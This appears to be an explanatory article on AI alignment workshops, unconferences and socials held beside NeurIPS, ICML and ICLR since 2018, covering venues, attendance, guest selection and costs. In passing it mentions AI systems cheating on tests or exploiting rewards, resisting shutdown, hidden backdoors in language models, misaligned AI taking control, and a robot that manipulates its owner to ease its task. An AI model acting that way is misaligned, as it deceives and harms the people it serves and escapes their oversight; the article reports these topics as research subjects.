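# Invited alignment workshops, unconferences and socials beside NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR

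## What these gatherings are and where they have been held

Since 2018, people who work on AI safety have held their own meetings in the same cities and weeks as the three leading machine learning conferences. Most are not part of the official conference programs. The meetings range from two days of talks for a few hundred guests to an evening of food and drinks near the convention center. The main series, the Alignment Workshop, began in San Francisco in February 2023. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization in Berkeley, California, later took it over. An older series, the AI Safety Unconference, first met in 2018.

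The three conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, and nearly all current AI systems use it. Researchers in most sciences publish mainly in journals, but in machine learning a paper at one of these conferences usually counts for more, so much of the field attends. Each conference meets once a year, usually in a new city, with ICLR in spring, ICML in July and NeurIPS around December. ICML 2026, in Seoul, had over 20,000 in-person attendees, according to a conference post reproduced on AIhub, a news site about AI research.

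AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, the wider field concerned with preventing serious harm from AI systems. A coding assistant that cheats on its tests is an alignment problem. AI safety also covers cases where an assistant does what its user wants, such as helping a criminal plan an attack. The Alignment Workshop covers more than alignment. *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (Tan, 2024) lists governance and tests for dangerous capabilities among the subjects of that edition.

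### Official workshops, listed socials and off-program events

The word "workshop" causes some confusion here because the conferences use it for official one-day meetings within their own programs, which they choose from competing proposals. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues) asked for in-person events of seven to nine hours. Organizers had to submit up to three pages on the topic, speakers and expected audience by 6 June, six months before the conference. Reviewers assessed the proposals, and the workshop chairs made the final choice. NeurIPS (2026) received 454 valid proposals and accepted 102, a little over one in five. Many accepted workshops then issue a call for papers, so researchers the organizers have never met can get onto the program.

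ICLR's *Call for Workshops* for 2027 lists safety as a suitable topic, grouped with fairness and privacy under the societal side of the field. A group that wants to discuss alignment at a flagship conference can therefore apply to hold an official workshop. The Alignment Workshop, despite its name, does not do this.

A social is an informal meetup, and some socials appear in the conference program. In its 2026 call for socials, NeurIPS offered a room from 7 to 9 p.m. for proposals that had at least two organizers from different institutions and would appeal to at least 150 to 200 people. A small committee selects the proposals, and the socials are open to all conference registrants but not to the public. ICML had 12 socials in 2026 and told attendees that there was "no waitlist, signup, or separate admission", provided they had registered for that day's part of the conference. ICML suggested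 AI safety to organizers as one of several themes.

At NeurIPS 2025 in San Diego, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute, a British government research body, held a social called "Agents Safety Panel". It was about the safety of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and was one of eight socials that NeurIPS (2025) accepted. The organizers planned a half-hour panel and a few questions, with the rest of the time for conversation over snacks.

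An off-program event shares only the city and dates with the conference. Its organizers find their own venue and keep their own guest list, and guests may not need a conference ticket. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also held one of these in San Diego, a social twenty minutes' walk from the convention center. It showed the address only to people who registered and put latecomers on a waitlist. For an earlier evening beside NeurIPS in Vancouver, each registration needed the host's approval. In San Diego, UK AISI therefore held one event open to any conference attendee and another with a guest list it controlled, though guests may have done much the same things at both.

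ICML warned on its 2026 website that any event calling itself an "ICML satellite" had no endorsement or affiliation unless the site explicitly listed it. The warning covered all outside events, not just safety meetings, and an Alignment Workshop beside ICML counts as unofficial under it.

At an unconference, participants propose and lead the sessions themselves, whereas at an ordinary conference a committee sets the schedule in advance. An unconference can take place inside or outside a program. The AI Safety Unconferences are named after this format. FAR.AI has also used it, and by Tan's count, nearly 100 people came to an informal unconference the day after the Vienna workshop.

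### The events since 2018

The table below covers the two main series. The dates and places of the Alignment Workshops come from FAR.AI's *Past Events* list. A dash in the last column means the figure is missing.

| Event | Date | City | Flagship conference | Organizer | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Unconference | 2018 | Montreal | NeurIPS | Independent organizers | – |
| AI Safety Unconference | 2019 | Vancouver | NeurIPS | Independent organizers | – |
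| AI Safety Unconference | 2022 | New Orleans | NeurIPS | Independent organizers | – |
| Alignment Workshop | 27–28 February 2023 | San Francisco | None | Researchers from AI labs and universities | 80 |
| Alignment Workshop | 10–11 December 2023 | New Orleans | NeurIPS | FAR.AI | 149 |
| Alignment Workshop | 21 July 2024 | Vienna | ICML | FAR.AI | 129 |
| Alignment Workshop | 24–25 October 2024 | Santa Cruz, California | None | FAR.AI | – |
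| Alignment Workshop | 23 April 2025 | Singapore | ICLR | FAR.AI | Over 150 |
| Alignment Workshop | 1–2 December 2025 | San Diego | NeurIPS | FAR.AI | Over 300 |
| Alignment Workshop | 2–3 March 2026 | London | None | FAR.AI | More than 200 |
| Alignment Workshop | 6 July 2026 | Seoul | ICML | FAR.AI | Nearly 200 |

All the attendance figures come from the host, FAR.AI, which gave exact numbers for New Orleans and Vienna and has published round ones since: "over 150" in *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), "over 300" in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), and "nearly 200" in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). The figures show roughly how large each workshop was, but they are a weak measure of growth, which has been uneven in any case. Vienna was smaller than NewOrleans. San Diego was about twice the size of Singapore, and Gleave (2025), in *AI in 2025*, called it the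 largest workshop yet. Adam Gleave founded FAR.AI, and the piece is based on his opening remarks at San Diego. The two editions since San Diego have been smaller.

The figures also leave out the evening socials, which drew more people than the daytime workshops. *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (Tan, 2024) reports that 149 people took part in the New Orleans workshop and over 500 came to the social. In Vienna, about 250 researchers came to what FAR.AI called an open social. Estimates of how many conference-goers these events reached therefore depend heavily on whether the socials are counted. The events were still small compared with the conferences. The Seoul workshop had about one guest for every hundred people at ICML that week.

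The workshop usually runs during the day or two before the main conference sessions, when many of the people its organizers want to attend are arriving. It ran the day before ICLR opened in Singapore, and in Seoul on 6 July, which ICML had set aside for tutorials and company exhibits.

Three of the eight Alignment Workshops were not held beside a flagship conference. The first took place in San Francisco, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The second was in October 2024 at Chaminade in Santa Cruz, about two hours' drive south of San Francisco. The third was in London, where *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) records more than 200 researchers, policymakers and practitioners. That is slightly more than attended the Seoul workshop four months later, when ICML was in the same city, so the series can attract a full audience without a conference nearby.

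Only five of the eleven flagship conferences held between the San Francisco workshop and the end of November 2026 had an Alignment Workshop alongside. NeurIPS 2024, for instance, had none; FAR.AI had held the Santa Cruz meeting some weeks before.

A conference does seem to change where the workshop can go. All three editions held without one were in or near the San Francisco Bay Area or in London, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their headquarters and many safety researchers live. The series has gone to Asia only when a conference was there, in Singapore and in Seoul. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense, since a guest from Berkeley is more likely to cross the Pacific for a week that includes ICML than for a single day of talks.

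FAR.AI also holds events alongside larger gatherings outside machine learning. In May 2026 it held a workshop with the Center for AI Safety on verifying how developers build AI systems, alongside IEEE S&P, a computer security conference in San Francisco. In September it hosted a meeting on AI and terrorism in New York during the United Nations General Assembly's high-level week.

### Invitation and application

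The first Alignment Workshop best fits the label "invitation-only". Researchers from leading AI companies and universities organized it, and FAR.AI describes the guests as "80 of the world's leading machine learning researchers", which sounds as if the organizers chose each guest individually.

Since the second workshop, members of the public have been able to ask to attend. Tan's February 2024 account of the New Orleans workshop ends with a link to a short form for people who want to attend future editions, and FAR.AI's accounts of the later workshops end similarly. The form is an expression of interest and doesn't guarantee a place. After the Singapore workshop, FAR.AI addressed readers who wanted "to be considered". "Selective admission" is the more accurate term for these later workshops because it covers both direct invitation and selection from applicants.

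FAR.AI still uses the stricter label "invite-only" for some events. On its *Events* page, it used the term for a September 2026 research workshop in Cambridge, Massachusetts, but not for any Alignment Workshop. The difference matters to a student with no contacts in the field, who can at least fill in a form for an Alignment Workshop. How much it matters depends on how many places go to people who use the form.

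### NeurIPS 2026 and ICLR 2027

NeurIPS 2026 is awkward to hold a meeting beside because, for the first time, it takes place at three sites. The main site is Sydney, from 6 to 12 December. Atlanta and Paris are official satellites, both from 9 to 13 December, according to the October newsletter (NeurIPS, 2026). Of the 102 official workshops, 48 are in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta. Six of the 13 invited speakers are in Sydney, four in Paris and three in Atlanta.

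The NeurIPS calendar lists the main sessions for 8 to 10 December in Sydney and 9 to 11 December at the other two sites, so hardly anyone can attend more than one. Off-program events work because the people their organizers want are already in town. This year those people are split among three cities on different continents, so an organizer has to pick one city or plan several events.

In late November, FAR.AI listed no Alignment Workshop beside any of the three conferences, but it is hosting a smaller event in Sydney with Gradient Institute, an independent Australian nonprofit, during the week of NeurIPS. The institute's *Research & Publications* page lists the event as "The State of Frontier AI Evaluation and Red Teaming". (Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) The event is part of a series of Sydney gatherings that the institute began in April 2026. The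 institute's *Launching Gradient Gatherings* described the first as a two-hour evening at the University of Sydney, with three speakers to start the discussion. If the December event follows that model, it will be closer to a social with talks than to an Alignment Workshop.

The institute also lists a gathering with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who has given the keynote at several Alignment Workshops. It covers what it would take to trust a safety claim when AI systems build other AI systems. The institute does not present this gathering as part of the conference week.

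Sydney has its own audience for AI safety events. In July 2026, the Australian AI Safety Forum at the University of Sydney drew 329 people, roughly three times as many as the first forum in 2024. That is more than most Alignment Workshops have drawn, even though the city had no flagship conference and ICML was taking place in Seoul the same week. NeurIPS planned socials at all three of its sites, Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, with most in Sydney.

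The next Alignment Workshop on FAR.AI's calendar is in San Francisco on the weekend of 24 and 25 April 2027. FAR.AI lists only the city and dates, but that is the weekend just before ICLR, which is also in San Francisco and holds its official workshops on 29 and 30 April, after the main conference. It would be the second Alignment Workshop beside ICLR, after Singapore, and the first in the Bay Area beside a flagship conference.

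## Why organizers met outside the official program

The organizers of these events have published little about why they stay out of the conference programs. FAR.AI describes who attends an Alignment Workshop and what they discuss, but not why the workshop is held outside the official program. Most of the likely reasons are therefore inferences from conference rules, dates and guest lists, and some have stronger support than others.

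### Too few official slots

A group that couldn't get an official workshop slot might book its own venue. No organizer of the AI Safety Unconference or the Alignment Workshop seems to have given this reason publicly, but it is plausible because NeurIPS 2026 accepted only 21.5% of workshop proposals for Sydney, 25.4% for Paris and 23.6% for Atlanta. NeurIPS attributed the differences to the number of proposals and rooms in each city. Paris and Atlanta had space for only 9 to 13 workshops a day, according to Zamzmi and colleagues.

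NeurIPS invited 1,021 people to review the workshop proposals, mostly from its lists of past top reviewers, and recruited 353. At least two reviewers assessed each proposal. They considered the importance and novelty of the topic, the speakers, the team's experience, the practical arrangements and the time for discussion. They also considered how the workshop differed from the hundreds NeurIPS had already hosted, and how diverse the organizers and speakers were in characteristics such as seniority, location and point of view. The workshop chairs used the scores but also tried to keep a balance among research areas, applications and theory.

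A safety proposal could get good reviews and still be rejected in favor of a workshop on another subject. It could also lose to another safety proposal, since the chairs had warned that they might accept only one or two workshops on overlapping topics. Belonging to a series counted neither for nor against a proposal, so a workshop's past success wouldn't have helped.

In 2026, NeurIPS also began refusing workshops with more than eight organizers and barred anyone from appearing on more than two proposals. Neither limit would have affected the Alignment Workshop much, as FAR.AI lists only five program committee members in *San Diego Alignment Workshop*. Other rules would have been harder to meet. Organizers cannot give talks at their own official workshop, though they can introduce it briefly or moderate a panel. An official workshop lasts one day, whereas the New Orleans and San Diego editions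 took two. The chairs also discouraged programs with a dozen or more invited speakers, and New Orleans had 12 presentations and 25 lightning talks. FAR.AI would probably have had to plan a rather different event to get a slot.

Competition for workshop slots was much weaker as recently as 2022, the year of the third AI Safety Unconference, when NeurIPS accepted 63 of 106 proposals (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops*). The number of proposals rose quickly over the next two conferences (Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues, 2023, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Workshops*; Salim, Han and colleagues, 2024, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops*). The ICLR figures come from *Workshops at ICLR 2025* (Sui, Alquier and colleagues) and ICLR's 2026 announcement.

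| Conference | Workshop proposals | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2022 | 106 | 63 | 59% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 167 | 58 | 35% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 204 | 56 | 27% |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 454 | 102 | 22% |
| ICLR 2024 | 103 | 20 | 19% |
| ICLR 2025 | 122 | 40 | 33% |
| ICLR 2026 | 135 | 40 | 30% |

A shortage of official workshop slots is a poor explanation for private meetings in 2022, when more than half of all proposals were accepted, though it may be a good reason to book a private venue in 2026. Alignment Workshops also did not appear where slots were scarcest. ICLR 2024 rejected four in five workshop proposals and had no Alignment Workshop beside it. FAR.AI held one in Singapore beside ICLR 2025, which had twice as many slots as the year before.

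There is no known case of NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR rejecting a workshop proposal on AI safety. This is only weak evidence that it never happened, because the conferences announce only the workshops they accept. In 2022 the NeurIPS chairs did not release the full reviews even to applicants. More than three-quarters of proposals were rejected in 2026, and some of those were very probably about safety. But there is no sign that safety proposals did worse than others, or that the organizers of the two main series turned to private events after a rejection.

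### Safety workshops inside the program

Alignment had a place in the official program before the first unconference. In December 2017, NIPS (now NeurIPS) hosted a workshop called "Aligned Artificial Intelligence". Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues gave it three themes in *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*: learning what people want when their preferences are complex, building systems that behave reliably, and coping with the limited knowledge and reasoning of both AI systems and their users. They also welcomed other work on alignment, so the organizers did not have to disguise the subject to get the workshop accepted.

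ICLR first hosted workshops on particular topics in 2019, including one called Safe ML. Around 100 people attended, according to *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* by Krakovna (2019), one of the organizers. The topics ranged from fairness to systems that exploit flaws in their reward, the score a system learns to maximize. One of the workshop's main goals, which an off-program event could have shared, was to bring together researchers who worked on the safety of current systems and those who worked on long-term risks.

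NeurIPS 2022 accepted a Workshop on Machine Learning Safety, which explicitly invited discussion of existential risk, the risk that AI could permanently end or cripple human civilization. Sedghi and colleagues list it on 9 December, a day for online workshops a week after the in-person ones in New Orleans. Many organizers that year had asked for an online slot, so the date was not necessarily a snub. But because the workshop was online, it did not give people in New Orleans a place to meet.

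The AI Safety Unconference met outside the official NeurIPS program on Monday 28 November 2022. Orpheus Lummis and Luduena offered up to 100 people a free day of moderated discussions, short talks and one-to-one meetings near the convention center (*AI Safety Unconference NeurIPS 2022*, 2022). That week Lummis also hosted a social on machine learning safety inside the official program with the AI researcher David Krueger, who had co-organized the 2017 alignment workshop, according to Trustworthy ML Resources' *NeurIPS 2022*. At least some organizers therefore worked both inside and outside the official program, and Lummis did both in the same week.

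Official conference programs continued to include safety workshops after FAR.AI took over the Alignment Workshop. In Vienna in 2024, ICML hosted a Workshop on the Next Generation of AI Safety five days after FAR.AI's event. It also hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Later that year, NeurIPS in Vancouver included the Safe Generative AI Workshop. The 2026 NeurIPS program includes the third edition of "Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond" in Sydney, and workshops on language model security in Paris and child safety in Atlanta.

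Some official workshops are large. The mechanistic interpretability workshop at NeurIPS 2025 drew over 600 people, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. That was about twice as many as the San Diego Alignment Workshop drew earlier that week. Exclusion from the official program therefore cannot fully explain the private events, and it is hard to argue that it has been even a large part of the reason for them since 2022.

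### Choosing the guests

Organizers of an official workshop choose the speakers but not the audience, since anyone with the right registration can attend. For its workshop at NeurIPS 2023, WiML, a group for women in machine learning, told people to buy either a "Workshops" or a "Conference" registration. WiML's own participation form did not count as registration.

Researchers still needed a ticket to attend the official workshops, even if they were already in the host city. When registration opened for NeurIPS 2018 in Montreal, the main conference sold out in 11 minutes and 38 seconds, and the tutorials and workshops sold out in about half an hour (Synced, 2018). The first AI Safety Unconference took place in Montreal that December, outside the conference's ticket system. It is unclear whether the ticket shortage influenced its organizers.

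FAR.AI comes closest to stating a reason in *Converging technical expertise to tackle AI Alignment*, where it describes the series as a meeting of "top machine learning researchers and practitioners from industry, academia, and government". It wants them to leave with a better understanding of the risks from advanced AI and how to address them. This suggests that some guests are experts in machine learning but new to alignment. A private host can reserve places for them alongside alignment specialists. The speakers at the first workshop in San Francisco were similarly mixed. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke about how misaligned AI could take control from humans, and theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a short talk on hidden backdoors in language models.

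In early 2022, many senior researchers had yet to be introduced to AI alignment. Vael Gates, who worked on interesting AI researchers in safety, interviewed 97 people with papers at NeurIPS or ICML 2021. Gates (2023) reported in *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* that about three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. In each interview, Gates presented the alignment problem and asked for the researcher's view. The interviews also covered the argument that a capable system would have reasons to resist being switched off, whatever its goal.

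Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 and got 82 replies. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work. Counting the other 15 people as "no" still leaves 43% of the original group reporting a lasting effect. That is a lot for a single conversation, and it gives some support for bringing senior researchers together with people who will argue the case with them.

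But the results are weak evidence about workshops. The interviews were one-to-one, the researchers judged the effect on themselves, and Gates had no comparison group. A lasting effect on someone's beliefs could also include becoming more skeptical. Gates also tried a survey of about five hours in which researchers read and responded to material on AI safety. Of the 28 people who finished the pilot, eight seemed fairly or highly interested in alignment afterwards and two seemed "actively aggravated". Gates thought this ratio "not great". The two projects used different measures, so they don't show that talking works better than reading. The retrospective includes safety workshops at the major conferences among the things that seemed worth having, and Gates did not argue for private meetings.

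The field has also changed since the interviews, which Gates finished in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. By December 2025, the official NeurIPS program included a two-and-a-half-hour tutorial on alignment that a curious senior researcher could attend. NeurIPS's *Human-AI Alignment* lists Yoshua Bengio as one of the speakers.

Interest in safety was still uneven. *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025*, an account by someone who had recently joined the AI safety company Timaeus, estimates that only half a dozen posters in the main conference, or 0.1% of the total, were specifically about safety. The writer had also heard that few people there knew what AGI (artificial general intelligence) stood for. These are one visitor's impressions of a conference with 29,000 attendees, and the same visitor found lively interest in safety at the workshops and side events. Still, they give some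 reason to think that hosts who want researchers from outside the field must invite them, because many won't come across the subject by chance.

Organizers have also come to use selection to limit attendance. Lim, who was in one AI safety fellowship, reports in *My First AI Safety Workshop* that about 15% of the fellows who applied to the 2026 London workshop were invited. These applicants were already interested in safety, so making room for newcomers to the subject cannot fully explain the selection.

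### Candor between competing companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compete, and their researchers may speak more freely when they know who is listening. A host with a guest list can also ask everyone to keep the discussion off the record, which is harder in a hall open to thousands. All three companies had people at the New Orleans workshop, and the San Diego program committee included Adam Kalai of OpenAI and Roger Grosse of Anthropic and the University of Toronto.

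FAR.AI promises guests "meaningful exchange", but it has not said that this depends on meeting outside the conference. The talks were not especially private. The organizers of the San Francisco workshop released recordings and transcripts that include the audience's questions and interruptions, and FAR.AI promised to post full sessions from San Diego. Researchers from the companies also speak in the official program. Kalai, for instance, gave the evaluation and oversight part of the NeurIPS alignment tutorial during the same week.

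If candor matters, it is more likely to matter in the parts of an event that nobody films. The San Diego program had breakout discussions and time for one-to-one conversations as well as talks. An official workshop can have these too, but its organizers can't tell a nervous company researcher in advance who will take part.

### Travel and dates

Many guests already have a reason to travel to a conference city, which explains the location and timing of the New Orleans workshop. Its funder, the foundation Good Ventures, records a grant for a two-day alignment workshop "in advance of NeurIPS 2023", recommended by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Shared travel doesn't explain why the workshop was outside the official program, because an official workshop would have had the same guests in the same city.

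Holding an event beside a conference does not solve every travel problem. When Lummis and Luduena announced the 2022 unconference, one interested reader replied that it looked "worryingly vague and last-minute", and later dropped out because the only flight that would have arrived in time had sold out. People who have booked travel around the main conference may need a new flight or an extra hotel night to attend something earlier.

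Timing is a better reason to hold the event independently. Official workshops usually come after the main conference, and individual organizers can't move theirs to the start of the week. ICML scheduled its 2026 workshops to begin four days after FAR.AI's event in Seoul, and the gap was the same at ICLR in Singapore. Guests who meet before the conference have several days to continue a conversation or plan work together. They are also less likely to be tired or on their way home. FAR.AI often mentions the early dates but has not given these benefits as its reasons.

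Even a workshop held early can clash with the official program. The alignment tutorial at NeurIPS 2025 ran from 9:30 to noon on 2 December, the second day of the San Diego Alignment Workshop. Bengio spoke at both, which the shared city made convenient, but a guest who wanted to hear the whole tutorial had to miss part of the workshop.

Private organizers can also start later. The organizers of the 2022 unconference apologized for how late it came together, while official workshops that year had a suggested paper deadline of 22 September. The 2026 proposal deadline is six months before the conference, and new models can change what people want to discuss in that time, although no organizer seems to have complained publicly about the gap.

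### No call for papers

Organizers who ask for papers can't fully control what they get. Half of Safe ML's submissions on near-term safety were about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a system fail. By Krakovna's count, 14 of the 35 accepted papers were on adversarial examples and only 5 were on long-term safety or alignment. Safe ML set out to cover both near-term and long-term safety, but this mix could reasonably have disappointed an organizer who wanted a day mainly about alignment.

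A private host can invite speakers on the subjects it thinks matter most. Speakers at an Alignment Workshop can also present finished work. NeurIPS tells the organizers of official workshops to discourage talks on papers that have already appeared at another machine learning conference, because it wants speakers to discuss work in progress. A talk on an established result may be more useful to an audience new to alignment.

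Avoiding a call for papers is a weak reason to meet outside the official program. NeurIPS workshop organizers need to publish a call only if they plan to include papers, and they can fill much of the day with invited talks and panels. A workshop made up entirely of talks would probably have done badly in review, but one with a few talks and plenty of discussion might have done well.

### What organizers gave up

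The first thing organizers lose outside the official program is free services. The *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Workshops* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) promised each official workshop a room, microphones, poster boards, live streaming, recording and five full conference registrations. Official organizers had to pay for catering and speakers' travel, but a private host has to pay for the venue as well. The New Orleans grant was $166,500, so FAR.AI and its funder evidently thought a separate event was worth much more than a free room.

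Organizers who meet outside the official program also lose the open competition for places on their schedule. NeurIPS expects a workshop that takes papers to have enough reviewers to give each one three reviews, and it bars organizers from assessing work from their own institution. This process is lighter than main-conference review, but it can bring in people the organizers don't know. At Safe ML it also produced some useful alignment work, including a paper Krueger presented on systems that learn to change their surroundings to make their task easier. In one example, a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee wakes the owner early because the answer is then easier to guess. A private program committee could have invited the same talk, but only if it had already known about the work or asked for proposals.

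Events outside the official program also lose the people who wander in. A conference-goer with a spare hour can look into an official workshop without having heard of its organizers. Socials in the program have a similar advantage. Tamirisa and Bharathi, in *ML Safety Social*, expected at least 150 people at their ICLR 2025 event, after drawing 150 to 300 to earlier ones at all three flagship conferences. An off-program event reaches only people who have heard about it, and for an Alignment Workshop they also need a place. The visitor from Timaeus thought the smaller audience was often an advantage, because unofficial workshops were more specialized and so more valuable. That is a fair point for people who already work on safety, but it doesn't help researchers at the conference who have never considered the subject.

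The conference's endorsement may matter most to junior researchers, who need to show that their subject is respectable. The announcement *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* treated the official workshop as a late sign that the subject was "gaining legitimacy as an academic field". An Alignment Workshop can't give researchers this recognition, even if it attracts famous speakers. NeurIPS (2025) told attendees to beware of unofficial events, and ICML issued a similar warning a year later.

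## How guests are chosen and who pays

The organizers of the first Alignment Workshop appear to have picked their 80 guests by hand, and there is no sign of a public call for applicants. The organizers came from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, the University of Cambridge and New York University. The published recordings feature 25 different speakers, so if the 80 includes them, almost a third of the guests also spoke.

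When the organizers posted the recordings online, they included a form for people interested in follow-up workshops. They addressed it to machine learning researchers, so a policy analyst might reasonably have thought it was not meant for them.

### The expression of interest

FAR.AI now has a single form for all its events, from the Alignment Workshops to a weekly seminar in Berkeley. People who want to speak at a workshop also use this form, according to *Converging technical expertise to tackle AI Alignment*. The form has no field for a paper or a talk abstract, so would-be speakers have to make their case in a few sentences about themselves.

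The *FAR.AI Events Expression of Interest Form* describes all the organization's programs as "invite-only" and says three times that applicants should not expect a reply. Applicants must give their position and organization, and can write "Independent" if they have no employer. They choose one category for their work and another for their institution, and select the events that interest them. FAR.AI asks for a short summary of their experience and interest in alignment, one to three sentences on their research, and the questions they most want to answer or make progress on at an event. It also asks whether they already do AI safety research and what they lack that would help them do more.

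Kyungeun Lim, who applied to the March 2026 London workshop, recalls an additional question about the people she hoped to meet there. That question isn't on the general form, so FAR.AI may have changed the form or used a separate one for London.

FAR.AI uses "invite-only" loosely. It wrote in *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop* that people could apply to its invite-only research workshop in Massachusetts and that it would review applications as they came in, so the term means only that nobody can simply buy a ticket.

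FAR.AI tells applicants that it may get in touch if their "background and interests align well" with a coming event, but it has published no fuller criteria for choosing guests. It also has not published the number of applicants, the share it accepts, or how many guests come through the form and how many it approaches directly.

On the form, FAR.AI "highly" prefers a link to Google Scholar, which lists a researcher's papers and their citation counts. This helps applicants with a publication record, while a good engineer or civil servant who has never written a paper has to rely on the summary. It is harder to guess how FAR.AI uses the question about current safety research. A "yes" suggests that the applicant will be able to follow the talks, but a host that wants to bring new people into the field might prefer a "no" from an accomplished machine learning researcher.

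Applicants must say on the form whether FAR.AI may share their profile with "select trusted partners" that have opportunities to offer. Those partners can then recruit applicants who agree, including people who are not invited. The form does not name the partners.

FAR.AI registered journalists separately for its London and Seoul workshops. It gave them badges that they had to keep visible and marked their profiles on the event's online platform. It also warned all attendees that breaking the media rules could limit their attendance at future events.

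### One newcomer's application

Lim's account is the most detailed public description of getting into an Alignment Workshop from outside. She had worked in physics research and on machine learning in industry before entering AI safety through ERA:AI, a fellowship in Cambridge, England. She puts the fellowship's acceptance rate at less than 1%. By her count, about four fellows got into the London workshop. They were 15% of the fellows who applied, which implies about 27 applicants.

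These are one fellow's estimates for one cohort, and the workshop's overall admission rate may differ. It could be lower than 15%, since the fellows had already come through a demanding selection, or higher if, for example, FAR.AI wanted to avoid inviting too many people from one program. Four fellows made up about 2% of the 200 or more people in London.

FAR.AI urged guests to use Swapcard, an app that listed everyone attending and let them book one-to-one conversations. Lim began receiving requests before she arrived and had three or four arranged meetings a day. She also had many more conversations over coffee and meals, and sometimes joined another pair's meeting when they were discussing something close to her own work.

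Lim's fellowship project was about machine unlearning, which means trying to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. The usual tests measure the model's answers, which can't show whether the knowledge is gone or the model has only stopped revealing it, so she wanted a measure based on the model's internals. She asked many of the guests why researchers study activations (the values a model computes for a particular input) more often than weights (the fixed numbers it learns in training). She worried that activations could be misleading because they change with every input.

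Some guests clearly preferred activations, while others saw drawbacks in both options and asked Lim what exactly she was trying to find out. She found that question more useful than any direct answer. Two people separately sent her to the same researcher, who had thought about the problem for longer and gave her comments as if he were reviewing a paper. Over coffee, another researcher showed her a paper in progress and suggested that they might collaborate after the fellowship.

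The talks gave Lim a quick survey of the field, but she got more from the conversations. She had expected a less friendly crowd and was surprised by how willing senior people were to talk to a newcomer. She thought selecting the guests helped, because everyone had "passed a certain bar", so they started with some trust in one another.

This is plausible, but her experience can't separate the effect of selection from that of everything else the organizers did. Guests also had a searchable list of names, two days of shared meals and scheduled time to meet people, all of which an open event could offer. Lim herself gives the app some of the credit, and she warns that her impressions come from one workshop, her first in the field. She was also one of the few her host chose. The 23 or so fellows who applied unsuccessfully might see the selection differently, but none of them seems to have written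 about it.

Her account is stronger evidence of what a place is worth. She was new to the field, and in two days she received expert criticism of her project and an offer of possible joint work. Explaining the project many times also left her with a much clearer description of it. Another fellow with an equally good project but no invitation would have had to arrange all this by emailing people individually.

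### Tickets, travel and visas

Invited guests may still have to pay. Tickets for the San Diego workshop in December 2025 reportedly cost between $250 and $1,300, with financial aid available. FAR.AI's page for the event, *San Diego Alignment Workshop*, lists no prices or terms for the aid, so it is unclear who paid which rate or how many people received help. If 300 guests had all paid within that range, FAR.AI would have collected between $75,000 and $390,000. The total would be lower if some of them were speakers or aid recipients who paid nothing.

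Prices for the later workshops are even harder to find. *London Alignment Workshop* and FAR.AI's corresponding page for Seoul don't mention ticket prices, travel grants or help with visas. FAR.AI may well have arranged these things privately with people it had already invited, but a student deciding whether to apply couldn't have learned the cost from either page.

For a guest from another continent, the flight and hotel can easily cost more than the ticket. If the workshop is beside a conference, the conference may already be paying for part of the trip. In 2026, ICML offered in-person aid that covered registration and seven nights in a hotel, but not travel, so a student who received it might have had a free place to stay in Seoul on the night of the Alignment Workshop. The London workshop was not beside a conference that could cover part of its guests' costs.

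ICML also promised that anyone who applied for aid by 18 May would get an answer by 1 June, five weeks before the conference. FAR.AI's applicants may never get an answer. This puts applicants from far away at a disadvantage even if FAR.AI judges everyone by the same standard, because people who need a visa or a cheap flight have to start early. It matters less to people who were going to the conference anyway, since they need to stay only an extra day or two.

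The UK AI Security Institute was more open about travel when it announced its Alignment Conference, planned for three days in London in October 2025. Irving (2025) promised some travel support in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*. Although the conference was invite-only, he posted the notice in a public chat for users of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The institute wanted more experts in theoretical computer science and software verification to work on safety, including people who had never done so.

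### What a place costs the organizers

The New Orleans workshop in December 2023 has the best-documented budget. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which had already supported FAR.AI that August, recommended a $166,500 grant for the workshop. That is about $1,117 for each of the 149 participants, or just under $560 per person per day.

The $1,117 is the subsidy per participant, which may differ from the cost. FAR.AI might have had other income, such as ticket sales or a second donor, in which case a place cost more. But if the same grant paid for food and drinks for the 500 or more people at the evening social, the workshop itself cost less per head. A grant can also cover staff time or be left partly unspent. The figure is enough to show that a place costs on the order of a thousand dollars, but it is too rough for a close comparison with another event.

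A San Diego guest who paid $250 would have covered less than a quarter of the New Orleans subsidy, and one who paid $1,300 would have more than covered it. But the San Diego event was two years later and twice the size, and its budget is not public.

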